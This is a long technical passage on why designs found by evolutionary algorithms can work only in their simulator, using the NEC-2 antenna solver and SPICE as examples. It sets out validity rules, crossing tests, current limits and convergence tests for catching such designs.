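# Checking evolved circuits and antennas for designs that work only in the simulator

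## How an evolved design can work only in its simulator

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by scoring a population of candidates, dropping the poor scorers, and making new candidates by recombining and randomly changing the good ones. Genetic algorithms and genetic programming are two types. Engineers have used these algorithms to design antennas since the early 1990s and electronic circuits for about as long, and some of the results look unlike anything an experienced designer would draw. Building and measuring thousands of candidates would cost far too much, so a program called a solver computes how each one would behave, and the search uses only those computed results.

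Every solver approximates the physics, so a search that tries enough candidates can find one that scores well mainly because of an error in the solver. Such a simulator-only design meets its specification in the solver used to evolve it but fails to meet it in reality. To catch these designs, engineers limit what the search may propose, repeat the simulation with a finer mesh, compare the result with physical bounds, run a second solver, simulate the variation among manufactured copies, and build a prototype. Which of these methods will catch a given design depends on how the error affected the score.

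### The design loop

Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe the complete loop they used to evolve an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites that flew in 2006. The loop starts with an encoding, a way of writing a design as data that a program can cut up and recombine. In the team's first version, each candidate was a small tree of construction instructions. One instruction added a wire of a given length at the current position, and three others turned the building direction about the x, y or z axis. Starting from a feed wire 0.4 cm long, the program followed the instructions to make one bent, branching arm, then placed four copies of it around the vertical axis at 90° intervals.

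The solver then computed two properties of the finished shape. The first, gain, is the power an antenna sends in one direction divided by the power that an ideal antenna, radiating equally in all directions, would send there. Engineers state this ratio in decibels (dB), ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 3 dB is about a factor of two and 10 dB is a factor of ten. They write the unit as dBi to show that the reference is the ideal antenna, or as dBic for circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. The second property, the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), measures how badly the antenna matches the cable that feeds it. A mismatch sends part of the signal back down the cable, where it interferes with the outgoing wave and makes the voltage vary along the cable. VSWR is the highest voltage divided by the lowest. A perfect match has a VSWR of 1, while an antenna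 reflects 4% of the power at 1.5 and 25% at 3.

ST5 at first needed a gain of at least 0 dBic everywhere between 40° and 80° from the vertical, with a VSWR below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency. The team turned these requirements into a fitness, the single number that the search tries to improve:

F = (VSWR term) × (gain error) × (gain outliers)

Lower values of F were better. The gain terms used the computed gain at 5° steps across the angles of interest. The first grew as the gain fell further below its target, and the second grew with the number of sample points below the required minimum. The VSWR term penalised candidates heavily above the limits of 1.2 and 1.5, more lightly just below them, and gave no reward for going below 1.1. Candidates with low F became parents, the solver evaluated their offspring, and the cycle repeated. Linden (1997),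 in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, reports that a run usually needs a few thousand simulations to reach a good design.

Every term in F comes from solver output. No metal antenna is measured during the loop, so the selection step cannot distinguish a good candidate from one that the solver overrates. Evolved designs can still be sound. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the ST5 team revised the encoding and the formula and had a new single-armed antenna within a month. The evidence that this antenna worked came from a chamber test, which it passed before it flew.

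### What the solvers compute

The most widely used solver for wire antennas is the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC), particularly its second version, NEC-2, which Burke and Poggio (1981) documented in *Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)-Method of Moments*. An antenna radiates because currents flow on it, so NEC numerically solves integral equations for the currents that a source or an incoming wave induces on the structure (theory manual, Section I).

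The technique is the method of moments. Suppose the wires conduct perfectly. The electric field along a wire's surface must then be zero, which means that the field from all the currents on the antenna has to cancel the field that the source applies. This condition ties the current at each point to the current at every other point. To make the problem finite, the solver divides the wires into N short straight segments, assumes a simple shape for the current on each segment with an unknown strength I, and enforces the condition once per segment. That gives N linear equations, one for each segment m:

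Z(m,1)·I(1) + Z(m,2)·I(2) + … + Z(m,N)·I(N) = V(m)

Here Z(m,n) is the effect at segment m of a unit current on segment n, and V(m) is the applied voltage, which is zero except at the feed, where the cable joins. The solver finds all N currents together. It then adds up their radiation in each direction to get the gain, and divides the voltage at the feed by the current there to get the impedance, from which it calculates the VSWR.

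Dividing a simulated antenna into more segments gives a closer approximation but slows the run. On the computers Linden had in 1997, simulating an antenna of under 100 segments took up to 20 seconds, so 3,000 candidates at that rate would take about 17 hours. Designers therefore have a strong reason to simulate coarsely, and Linden advises those short of computer time to use larger segments than they otherwise would.

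The standard solver for circuits is SPICE, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. Its input lists the components and the points, called nodes, where they join. SPICE models each kind of component mathematically, using Ohm's law for a resistor and a much longer set of equations for a transistor. The currents flowing into any node must sum to zero, and SPICE finds the voltages that satisfy this condition at every node simultaneously. To simulate a circuit over time, it solves the equations again at each of many small time steps.

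### Why selection amplifies solver error

When a slightly inaccurate solver scores many candidates, the top score is more likely to be too high than too low, because an error that raises a candidate's score can help put it at the top. This happens even if the solver favours no design in particular, so that a candidate picked at random is as likely to score too low as too high.

An example with invented figures illustrates the size of the effect. The true gains of 10,000 candidate antennas vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 dB, and the solver adds to each an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. If the gains and errors are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12 dB. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the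 mean, so the winner's score is 3.85 × 1.12 ≈ 4.3 dB above the average candidate's. Error accounts for 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth, of the variance, and for the same share of the winner's lead. About 0.9 dB of the lead is therefore error, and the real antenna would beat the average by about 3.4 dB.

Linden argues that a genetic algorithm can tolerate a solver with poor absolute accuracy, because in most cases the search only needs to rank the candidates correctly. These figures partly support him. A perfect solver would have led to a candidate 3.85 dB above average, so the noise reduces the real performance of the chosen design by only about 0.4 dB. It has a larger effect on the winner's score, which is too high about 97 times in 100. A winning design that clears its specification by 0.5 dB in the solver would miss it in reality about four times in five.

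The share of apparent improvement that comes from solver error can also grow during a run. Late in a search, the surviving designs resemble one another, and their true gains may differ by only 0.25 dB while the solver's errors still differ by 0.5 dB. Error then accounts for four fifths of any further apparent improvement.

Rare large errors do much more damage than common small ones. If each of the same 10,000 candidates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a false 10 dB, about ten will have the error. The highest-scoring of these will be around 11.7 dB above average, compared with 4.3 dB for the highest-scoring candidate without the error. One without the error can realistically win only if none of the 10,000 has it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000. The winning antenna would actually be only about 1.4 dB better than average, well behind the best candidate without the error. Even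 if the error were only 3 dB, a candidate with it would win about seven times in ten.

This fault shifts the solver's average error by only 0.01 dB, so it would barely show up in ordinary measures of accuracy. An engineer who built and measured 100 randomly chosen candidates would have a nine-in-ten chance of including none of the affected designs, and might reasonably conclude that the solver is accurate to within half a decibel. That is true for nearly all antennas but not for the one the search returns, so Linden's condition that the ranking be correct fails at the top of the ranking.

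The calculation assumes that gains follow a normal curve, that errors are independent, and that a single large sample can stand in for a search of many generations. Real gains have physical upper limits, so their distribution has a shorter upper tail than the normal curve, and with the same solver noise, error would tend to make up more of the winner's lead. Real errors are correlated, because similar shapes share similar errors and offspring inherit the geometry that caused the solver's errors in their parents. In a real search, a false high scorer also becomes a parent, and its descendants can take over the population within a few generations, so a flaw far rarer than 1 in 1,000 may be enough to produce a false winner once the search has reached it. But a search that starts far from the flawed region may never reach it, and no general figure exists for how often such a search does.

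### A known habit of evolutionary search

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from people who run evolutionary searches and observed that these searches often amplify and exploit flaws in simulated physics. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated their motion with a simple step-by-step method whose errors built up when movement was fast, and the search settled on creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly and drew energy from the accumulated error. In a later project on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and selection produced bodies of only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that the program applied to push them out drove the robots along.

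Fixing one flaw in a simulator did not always prevent a search from exploiting another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted. The search got an excellent score by placing all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search got another excellent score with an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

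The collection shows that this happens in many kinds of simulator. It doesn't show how often, because the editors chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for their interest. None of the simulator faults it describes involves an antenna or a simulated circuit. Its one electronic case, by Adrian Thompson, is a circuit evolved on a real chip, without a solver. The argument for antennas and circuits therefore has to rest on cases from those fields.

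### Five kinds of failure

A design can fail on leaving the simulator for quite different reasons, and the remedy differs with the reason.

- *Discretisation error* comes from cutting a structure or a span of time into pieces that are too coarse or badly proportioned. An antenna whose high gain disappears when the engineer halves the length of its segments is an example.
- An *out-of-range model* is an approximation used where its assumptions do not hold. NEC-2 assumes thin wires, and *Section II* of its user's guide warns that if two wires meet at so sharp an angle that one lies partly inside the other, the results are meaningless.
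- A *missing limit* is a real constraint that the model leaves out. Linden gives the case of a small antenna that shows very high gain because strong fields store energy around perfectly conducting wires at no cost, when resistance in real metal would prevent such fields.
- *Idealised surroundings* are a simplified environment in the model, such as the perfect, infinite sheet of metal that Linden's input files place under an antenna whose real base plate has edges.
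- A *fragile design* is one that the solver predicts correctly at its exact nominal values but that fails under ordinary manufacturing variation. Linden notes that an antenna with a bandwidth below 1% is so sensitive to its dimensions that a slight change may take it out of its band altogether.

Fragility differs in kind from the other four because the fault lies in the specification. Take an antenna for 2 GHz that works over a band 0.5% wide, 5 MHz either side of the centre. A quarter-wavelength element is about 37.5 mm long. If the workshop makes the whole antenna 0.25% too large, an error of less than 0.1 mm on that element, the centre of the band moves by 5 MHz and the intended frequency sits at the band's edge. The solver correctly computed the behaviour of an antenna with exactly the stated dimensions, and a perfect solver would have led to the same design. The fitness function scored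 only the nominal design, but the buyer wanted most of the manufactured copies to work, and nobody had written that requirement down. The remedy is to include manufacturing variation in the specification.

The boundaries between the other four are less clear. An engineer can treat a missing limit on a transistor's current as a gap in the circuit model or as a missing constraint in the fitness function, and can fix it in either place. A design can also benefit from several failures at once.

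### Verification and validation

In simulation testing, verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations are right for the object being simulated. Discretisation error is a failure of verification, and so is a programming fault. In one example from Lehman and colleagues' collection, a force too large for the computer's number format rolled over to zero, which gave a simulated aircraft landing a perfect score. Out-of-range models, missing limits and idealised surroundings are failures of validation. A program may accurately solve the equations for a lossless antenna on an infinite plate, but the real antenna has resistance and its plate has edges. A fragile design can fail when built even if the simulator has neither kind of fault.

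A simulated result can converge and still be wrong. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020), which developed NEC, reports in a manual for the code that NEC-2 converged to the wrong solution where a wire changes radius. The error arose because NEC-2 placed the current on the wire's axis and assumed that the current had a smooth form. An engineer who kept shortening the segments near such a change in radius would have seen the result settle at a false value.

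The checks on evolved designs divide between the two questions as follows.

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the search may propose | Neither directly; they keep candidates within the range where earlier tests support the solver |
| Finer mesh or time step | Verification, in part: whether the pieces are small enough |
| Physical bounds | Either: a violation proves that something is wrong without showing what |
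| Second solver | Verification if it solves the same equations by another method; some validation if it also makes different assumptions |
| Tolerance analysis | Neither; it tests whether the design survives manufacturing variation |
| Built prototype | Validation: how the object itself behaves |

Tolerance analysis depends on other checks to show that the solver is accurate. It simulates many slightly altered copies of a design, normally in a solver the engineer already trusts. If the solver's results for the nominal design are wrong, its results for the copies will probably be wrong in the same way, and the fraction that appears to pass will be a poor guide to how many would work when built. A single prototype includes all the physics, but it can't show how performance varies between copies.

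## Restricting the search to designs the solver can model

The check that takes the least computation comes before the solver runs. A solver's manual usually lists its assumptions about the object being simulated. An engineer can turn each assumption into a test and withhold a normal score from any candidate that fails. These tests detect out-of-range models, missing limits and some discretisation error, because these faults show up in a design's geometry or computed currents.

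The engineer first lists the solver's assumptions, using the manual and published comparisons between the solver's results and measurements, and then writes each one as an inequality that a program can evaluate. For instance, "the wires must be thin" becomes an upper limit on the wire's radius divided by the wavelength. Many of these inequalities depend only on the geometry, so the program can test them before the simulation. Others, such as a limit on the current through a transistor, depend on the solver's output, so the program tests them after the simulation but before selection. The engineer also has to decide what happens to a candidate that fails.

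### Reject, penalise, repair or encode

Rejection discards the candidate or gives it the worst possible score. This is simple, saves solver time, and keeps the false score out of the population, but it works badly when most candidates fail. Suppose each pair of wires in a random antenna has a 1% chance of crossing, independently of the other pairs. An antenna with 10 wires has 45 pairs, and about 64% of such antennas have no crossing. With 25 wires there are 300 pairs, and only about 5% of antennas have no crossing, so the search would reject about 19 candidates in 20, including many that are one small change from a legal design.

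A penalty lowers the score by an amount that grows with the violation, so selection still favours candidates that nearly satisfy the rule over those that badly break it. But the rest of the score still comes from the solver. If a crossing adds a false 10 dB to an antenna's gain and the penalty deducts 3 dB, the design keeps a false advantage of 7 dB. One alternative is to skip the simulation for any candidate that breaks a rule, rank it below every legal candidate, and order the illegal ones by the size of the violation alone. Ordinary penalties suit requirements such as power consumption, where the solver's figures may still be valid on both sides of the limit.

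Repair changes an illegal candidate into a legal one. In one of Linden's search spaces, the genes list points in a plane and the pairs of points that wires connect. The program draws the wires in order and leaves out any wire that would cross an earlier one. No candidate fails for having crossed wires, but the genes can describe wires that the antenna lacks. A child inherits the genes for a missing wire, and the wire may reappear if the one it crossed has moved.

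An encoding can also make a violation impossible to express. If the genes choose each wire's length from a list that begins at the shortest legal length, no candidate can contain a shorter wire. This adds no computation during the run and needs no penalty weight. It works well for rules about single parts, but rules about pairs of parts are much harder to build in, because whether a wire crosses any other depends on where all the others are.

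### The NEC-2 rules and their reasons

An appendix to Linden's thesis lists the conditions under which NEC-2's results are valid, compiled from the code's documentation and published tests. The *Structure Modeling Guidelines* section of the NEC-2 user's guide gives the physical reasons for most of these conditions.

Segments should be no longer than a tenth of a wavelength. NEC-2 computes the current only at the centre of each segment, so the segment length sets the finest detail the solver can represent. The guide recommends a twentieth of a wavelength or less in critical regions of an antenna and allows somewhat longer segments on long wires without abrupt changes.

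Segments can also be too short. The current that NEC-2 assumes on each segment includes a constant term and a cosine term. On a segment a tenth of a wavelength long, the cosine falls about 5% from its central value, enough for the solver to separate the two terms. On a segment a thousandth of a wavelength long, it falls by about five parts in a million. The terms are then nearly identical, so rounding errors begin to affect the answer. The guide therefore advises against segments shorter than about a thousandth of a wavelength.

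In practice, the wire's thickness usually sets a higher minimum segment length. Current in a real wire at these frequencies flows on the surface, but to save time, NEC-2's standard method models it as a thin filament along the axis, an approximation called the thin-wire kernel. This causes little error when a segment is long compared with its radius. In shorter segments, the computed current can show false oscillations near a free end of a wire or near the feed. An optional extended kernel spreads the current evenly around the surface and adds a correction term, which makes shorter segments usable.

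According to the guide, the ratio of segment length to radius must exceed about 8 in the standard kernel to keep the error below 1%, but may be as low as 2 in the extended one. These figures refer to the field that a segment's own current produces at the segment. Errors in the final currents tend to be smaller, and the guide reports reasonable currents at ratios down to about 2 with the standard kernel and 0.5 with the extended one. Linden's appendix gives 2 for 1% accuracy and 0.5 for reasonable results, without saying that both limits are for the extended kernel. An engineer who used them in a program with the standard kernel would accept segments four times too short. The ratio itself can also be misread, since *Within the Lines*, a tutorial on NEC-2, divides by the wire's diameter and so gives the standard limit as 4.

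The wire must also be thin, with a circumference much smaller than the wavelength. NEC-2 computes only the current that runs along the wire and assumes that it is equally strong all the way around. That assumption fails if the field changes appreciably across the wire's thickness. Another tutorial, *Appreciating EK*, gives the example of a Yagi antenna, which is a row of parallel rods on a common boom. A metal boom affects the rods in a real antenna but not in NEC-2. The tutorial attributes the difference to currents that vary around the circumference.

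In NEC-2, wires connect only where the ends of their segments meet. The program treats two ends as joined if the gap between them is less than about a thousandth of the shortest segment's length. If two segments touch anywhere else, it models no current flowing between them, although current would flow between real wires.

Closely spaced parallel wires should have matching segments. NEC-2 tests the electric field at the centre of each segment. When two wires are closer together than a segment is long, the field from one varies sharply along the other. If the segments match, each test point faces the centre of a segment on the neighbouring wire. If the segments are unequal, some test points face joints instead, and the uneven errors can appear as ripples in the computed current.

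### An example at 8.47 GHz

Take a frequency of 8.47 GHz and a wire radius a of 0.32 mm. The wavelength λ is the speed of light divided by the frequency, about 35.4 mm. For a segment of length Δ, the rules give these limits:

| Rule | Test | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Longest segment | Δ ≤ λ/10 | 3.54 mm |
| Longest segment in critical regions | Δ ≤ λ/20 | 1.77 mm |
| Shortest segment, extended kernel, 1% error | Δ ≥ 2a | 0.64 mm |
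| Shortest segment, standard kernel, 1% error | Δ ≥ 8a | 2.56 mm |
| Shortest segment for numerical reasons | Δ ≥ λ/1000 | 0.035 mm |
| Thin wire | 2πa/λ much less than 1 | 0.057 |

The extended kernel allows segments between about 0.64 mm and 3.5 mm long, while the standard kernel allows only 2.56 mm to 3.54 mm. The feed wire on the first ST5 antenna is 4 mm long, which is too long for one segment. Cutting it in half gives segments of 2 mm, or 6.25 radii, which the extended kernel can model to within 1% but the standard kernel cannot. No wire between 3.54 and 5.12 mm long, or between 7.08 and 7.68 mm, can be divided into equal segments that satisfy the standard kernel's limits. The finer segments that the guide recommends for critical regions are also too short for the standard kernel, since 1.77 mm is only 5.5 radii.

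Choosing the extended kernel does not solve the problem for a bent antenna. NEC-2 uses the standard kernel at every bend, whatever the user selects. Short segments at a bend raise a further difficulty, because the point where the solver tests the field on one wire may lie inside the other wire. Let α be the angle between the two wires, so that 180° means no bend at all. If both wires have radius a, the surface of one at the middle of its segment stays clear of the other when

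tan(α/2) > 2a/Δ

The angle must exceed about 21° for segments of 3.54 mm, 28° for 2.56 mm, 65° for 1 mm and 90° for 0.64 mm. The shortest segment that the ratio of 2 permits therefore cannot be used at a right-angled or sharper bend. This condition is only a minimum because, according to the guide, the computed currents close to a sharp joint may be unreliable even where the wires do not overlap.

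Accuracy falls off gradually around these limits, and selection may push candidates right up to them. Setting the tests slightly inside the published values leaves a margin. A convergence test must also stay within the limits, because repeatedly halving the segment length eventually makes the segments too short for their radius.

### Wires that cross without joining

Lengths and radii are easy to read from the input file, but crossings need a calculation. Let the centre line of one wire start at P and run along the vector u, and let the other start at Q and run along v. Points on them are P + s·u and Q + t·v, where s and t go from 0 at the start of each wire to 1 at its end. Writing w = P − Q, the two infinite lines are closest at

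s = [(u·v)(v·w) − (v·v)(u·w)] / D

t = [(u·u)(v·w) − (u·v)(u·w)] / D

D = (u·u)(v·v) − (u·v)²

where a dot between two vectors means their scalar product. If s and t both lie between 0 and 1, the distance between the centre lines is the length of w + s·u − t·v. If either falls outside that range, or if D is zero because the wires are parallel, the program measures from each of the four wire ends to the other wire and takes the smallest distance. The candidate fails if the result is less than the sum of the two radii and the wires do not share an end.

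Suppose one wire runs from (0, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0) and another from (4, −3, 0.5) to (4, 5, 0.5), in millimetres. Their centre lines are closest at s = 0.4 and t = 0.375, measured as fractions of each wire's length, where they are 0.5 mm apart. If each wire has a radius of 0.32 mm, the centre lines must be more than 0.64 mm apart to keep the wires from touching. The real wires would therefore collide, and current would pass between them, but NEC-2 would simulate two separate wires. A stricter test would require a clearance of several radii. Wires that share an end need the angle test instead.

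An antenna with 25 wires needs 300 of these comparisons, which together take a tiny fraction of the time a simulation takes. When the program finds a crossing, it can also repair the design by splitting both wires there and moving the new ends to a common point, so that the solver models the joint a workshop would solder.

Linden introduced his rule against drawing crossed wires because crossings made NEC-2 report either "no gain at all, or falsely high gains". Selection discards the antennas with no gain but breeds from those with overstated gain. Linden says the rule limited the number of infeasible antennas reaching the solver, but gives no count.

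Linden's preliminary experiments with tree-shaped antennas had no such rule. Each node of the tree held a direction, and the program drew a wire from every parent node to its children. Every wire was a single segment 0.075 wavelengths long, so none could exceed the upper limit on segment length. The encoding did not prevent wires from crossing. Linden kept the trees nearly flat to obtain the required polarisation, but let the wires move slightly out of the plane so that fewer would cross.

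The search returned two tangled antennas, each with a computed gain of 20.7 dBi, about 117 times the intensity of the ideal antenna. Linden thought they had "almost certainly" violated the simulator's assumptions, because wires probably touched away from the ends of their segments, and that the high gains were very likely false. This is a well-informed suspicion, but he reports no measurement of either antenna and no new simulation with the crossings removed. He thought the general shape of the computed radiation pattern was probably right, since crossings tend to distort the overall gain more than the pattern. The crossing test could have shown from the coordinates whether the wires touched, but only a valid simulation or a measurement could show how much of the 20.7 dBi was real.

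### Currents that would destroy the part

In circuit simulation, missing limits cause more trouble than geometry. SPICE's transistor equations don't model burnout, so the simulator still gives results at currents that would destroy the transistor.

One programmer ran into this problem while evolving an inverter, a circuit whose output goes low when its input goes high. The search could use up to four components, chosen from resistors and two common types of small transistor, with a 5 V supply. The fitness function rewarded an output that switched at an input of 2.5 V and ignored current. A good circuit appeared within 78 generations. The programmer then plotted its currents and found that the supply was delivering up to 200 mA and that 210 mA flowed into the base of one transistor, which normally takes only a small controlling current. The programmer judged that a real transistor would probably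 break.

The same program evolved a voltage reference, which should hold its output at 2.5 V while the supply varies from 4 to 10 V. The evolved circuit contained a resistor of only 20 Ω that drew a heavy current. Replacing it with a 10,000 Ω resistor reduced the supply current to between 0.5 and 1.4 mA, but the output fell to about 1.3 V, so the heavy current had been bringing the circuit closer to its specification. The simulated currents showed the fault in both circuits, but failure in hardware is only a prediction, because the programmer did not build the voltage reference and reported no hardware test of the inverter.

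Professional researchers have deliberately left out the same limit. John Koza's group used genetic programming to evolve circuits that matched the function of patented inventions. In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues state that none of their earlier runs culled badly flawed circuits, including those "drawing enormous amounts of current", because they wanted a "clean hands" demonstration, in which the search succeeded with as little human knowledge of electronics as possible. They add that this aim is irrelevant to an engineer who needs a working circuit. Their statement is about candidates within the runs and does not show that any winning circuit would have burned out.

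For their next project, an amplifier, they measured the current each circuit drew from the positive and negative supplies and removed circuits that drew too much. They also severely penalized circuits with no connection to an input, an output or a source of power. Supply current was part of a fitness measure with 16 elements, many of which worked as thresholds. A circuit lost points until it reached an acceptable level and earned no credit for improving beyond it, so the engineers did not have to decide how much extra gain a small reduction in current was worth.

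Limiting only the supply current can miss current that enters through the signal input, or an overloaded transistor in a circuit whose total consumption is reasonable. A fuller test takes the voltage and current of every component at every point of the simulation, multiplies them to get the power, and compares all three with the maximum ratings on the manufacturer's data sheet. This test needs no extra simulation because SPICE has already computed the voltages and currents. Restricting the range of resistor values gives only limited protection, because a path from the supply to ground may run through transistors alone.

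Recent work still uses constraints of this kind. Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes (2024), in *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms*, evolved amplifiers from individual transistors and resistors, and their requirements included low input current and a limit on power. They also matched transistor lengths to the solver's models. For speed, they simulated their first amplifier with SPICE's simplest model of a MOS transistor, the type used in most chips. They fixed every transistor's length at 10 µm, which they describe as the smallest recommended for that model, so the search could change only the widths. When they moved to transistors 0.5 µm long, they switched to a more detailed model.

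Their fitness multiplies several factors between 0 and 1. For a quantity that should be small, such as power, each factor has the form

factor = 1 − exp[−(desired value / achieved value) / weight]

This works as a limit only if the weight is high enough. With a weight of 0.2, a circuit that uses exactly the desired power gets a factor of 0.99, and one that uses ten times as much gets 0.39. With a weight of 0.01, the circuit using ten times the power still gets more than 0.999, which barely penalizes the excess. A weight can also be too high. Campilho-Gomes and his co-authors report that when the penalty on the number of components was too strong early in a run, the search could hardly reach a useful circuit, so they began with a low weight and raised it as the best circuits improved. That is reasonable for a preference such as a small number of parts, but a current that would destroy a transistor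 needs a firm limit, at least by the end of the run.

### Operating regions and trusted blocks

A circuit can keep every current within its rating and still depend on an inaccurate part of the transistor model. A MOS transistor has several operating regions. It can be off, behave roughly like a resistor, or be in saturation, where its current depends mainly on the voltage at its controlling terminal, the gate. McConaghy and Gielen report in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that SPICE's transistor models have known faults, including abrupt changes where one region meets the next, and that designers consciously avoid regions where the models are inadequate.

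Human designers choose an operating region for each transistor and accept a design only if the simulation shows every transistor in its chosen region. To be in saturation, a simple transistor needs a gate voltage above a threshold and a voltage across it greater than that excess. If the threshold is 0.4 V and the gate is at 0.6 V, the excess is 0.2 V. A transistor with 0.23 V across it passes by 0.03 V, but an engineer who requires a 0.05 V margin would reject it.

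McConaghy and Gielen point out that genetic programming normally lacks such tests because it doesn't assume which region a transistor will operate in. An evolved circuit has no designer's plan to compare with the simulation. One substitute is to require every transistor to operate clearly inside any one region, and to reject circuits that depend on a transistor near a boundary.

A search can be limited to circuits built from blocks that engineers already trust. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) presents MOJITO, a system that does this with blocks specified by experts. The blocks form a grammar, a set of rules stating which may appear inside which others. A related patent application, Solido Design Automation's *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, describes three types of block.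 An atomic block can be a single component, a compound block combines others in a fixed arrangement, and a flexible block offers a choice between alternatives. If an amplifier had four possible input stages, five loads and six output stages, the search could assemble 120 circuits, and an engineer would recognise the structure of each. The application describes a search space of thousands of circuits.

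McConaghy and colleagues call the results "trustworthy by construction". That guarantee covers how the components connect but not their sizes, which the search still sets. A familiar arrangement with badly chosen sizes can put a transistor in the wrong operating region or overload it. Trusted blocks therefore work best when combined with current limits and tests of operating region.

Blocks may also shorten the search. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reproduces results from a thesis by Thanwa Sripramong. Three runs with a library of small subcircuits finished within 18 generations of 5,000 circuits each. A run without the library had not finished after 199 generations of 10,000. Four runs with different population sizes are weak evidence for a particular speed-up, but the gap is large.

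### Good designs that constraints exclude

The usual argument for evolutionary design is that it finds solutions people would overlook, and every constraint removes some possible solutions. Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes avoided predefined blocks because, they argued, blocks limit the novelty of the circuits. A restrictive encoding can also accidentally exclude useful designs. In the doctoral thesis *Automated Flat Circuit-Level Topology Generation*, Campilho Gomes (2024) first gave the algorithm a fixed set of components and let it change only the connections. This produced simple logic gates but did not scale to more complex circuits. Letting the number of components vary made amplifiers possible.

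This objection matters more for some constraints than for others. Rules such as NEC-2's exclude designs the solver can't score reliably. A tree antenna with crossed wires might be excellent, but a simulation that treats touching wires as separate provides little evidence either way. An engineer can still explore such shapes by joining the wires at the crossings or using a solver that can model them. Without the rule, the search would probably return a design with a false score.

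Trusted blocks exclude circuits that SPICE may simulate well, so restricting the search to them does reduce novelty. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a mistake would cost. McConaghy and Gielen note that the masks for manufacturing a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that an unfamiliar circuit significantly raises the chance of having to make them again. Someone assembling four components on a bench risks very little. Solido Design Automation describes a compromise in which the search may invent new structures, but the program tracks each departure from the known blocks and rewards it only if it improves performance. A designer can then concentrate on the unfamiliar part. Even this method covers only the kinds of circuit that analog designers have already worked on.

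Constraints also catch only the errors that somebody has thought of. McConaghy and Gielen describe evolved circuits that scored well but were useless because they had too many long, narrow transistors. They fixed this by limiting the ratio of width to length, but note that each such fix takes time, because the problem must be detected and corrected and the search run again. A Solido Design Automation patent also describes plugging these "holes in goals" as tedious and without guarantees. This is not independent confirmation, since McConaghy is the inventor and the patent promotes an alternative, but the antenna rules show the same difficulty. A candidate could pass every test in Linden's appendix and still join a thick wire to a thin one, where NEC-2 can converge to the wrong answer. An engineer who knows about this error can remove it by using an encoding that gives every wire the same radius.

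## Refining the mesh and testing results against physical limits

An engineer can also look for signs of error in a finished design without knowing what the error is. Much of this work needs only the solver that scored the design. The engineer reruns the solver with finer settings, checks its output against laws that every real antenna or circuit obeys, and simulates conditions slightly away from the design point.

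### The convergence test

In a convergence test, the engineer halves the length of every segment, runs the solver again and compares the results. Two runs show whether the answer moved, and a third shows whether it is approaching a limit. With many numerical methods, the error shrinks roughly as a power of the segment length h:

f(h) ≈ f₀ + C·h^p

Here f(h) is the computed gain, f₀ is the value it would reach with infinitely short segments, C is a constant, and p is the order of convergence. If p is 2, halving the segments cuts the error to a quarter. Runs at h, h/2 and h/4 give results f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are enough to find the unknowns:

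p = log₂[(f₁ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₃)]

f₀ ≈ f₃ + (f₃ − f₂) / (2^p − 1)

The first formula gives the observed order of convergence. The second is Richardson extrapolation, which estimates the limit. Two invented antennas show how they work:

| Segment length | Gain of antenna A | Gain of antenna B |
|---|---|---|
| h | 8.40 dBi | 12.0 dBi |
| h/2 | 8.10 dBi | 11.2 dBi |
| h/4 | 8.025 dBi | 10.5 dBi |

A's gain changes by 0.30 dB and then by 0.075 dB. The ratio is 4, so p is 2 and the extrapolated gain is 8.00 dBi. B's gain falls by 0.8 dB and then by 0.7 dB, which gives p ≈ 0.19 and an extrapolated gain of 5.6 dBi. That is 4.9 dB below the last computed value, too far to trust the extrapolation, so B's gain remains unknown. With the coarsest segments, B would have ranked above A by 3.6 dB.

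Each quantity in the specification needs its own test, because one can converge while another keeps changing. Cebik's *The Average Gain Test* describes a square loop with thick horizontal wires and thin vertical ones. In NEC-2, its gain stayed at about 3.6 dBi, but its feed impedance varied widely with the number of segments. Stearns's *Antenna Modeling for Radio Amateurs* (2017) also advises checking that small changes in the position or type of the source make little difference.

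NEC-2 and NEC-4 normally place the source in the middle of a segment, so a centre-fed antenna needs an odd number of segments, but doubling that number to refine the mesh makes it even. For NEC-4, Burke (2019) suggests in *NEC-5 Validation Manual* applying half the voltage to each of the two central segments. If the segments are half as long as before, this also keeps the source the same width. A narrower source gap adds capacitance at the feed, which can make the computed impedance appear not to converge. In Burke's NEC-4 tests, making the feed segment shorter than its neighbours gave the wrong input admittance (the current at the feed divided by the voltage), and the error grew as the segment shrank.

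### When finer segments make the answer worse

Segments that are too short for their radius cause errors because the standard thin-wire approximation puts the current on one line and tests the field on another, one wire radius away. At that distance, two neighbouring segments much shorter than the radius produce almost the same field, so their equations are nearly identical. The equations hardly constrain large currents that alternate in sign from one segment to the next, because the fields of these currents almost cancel at the test points.

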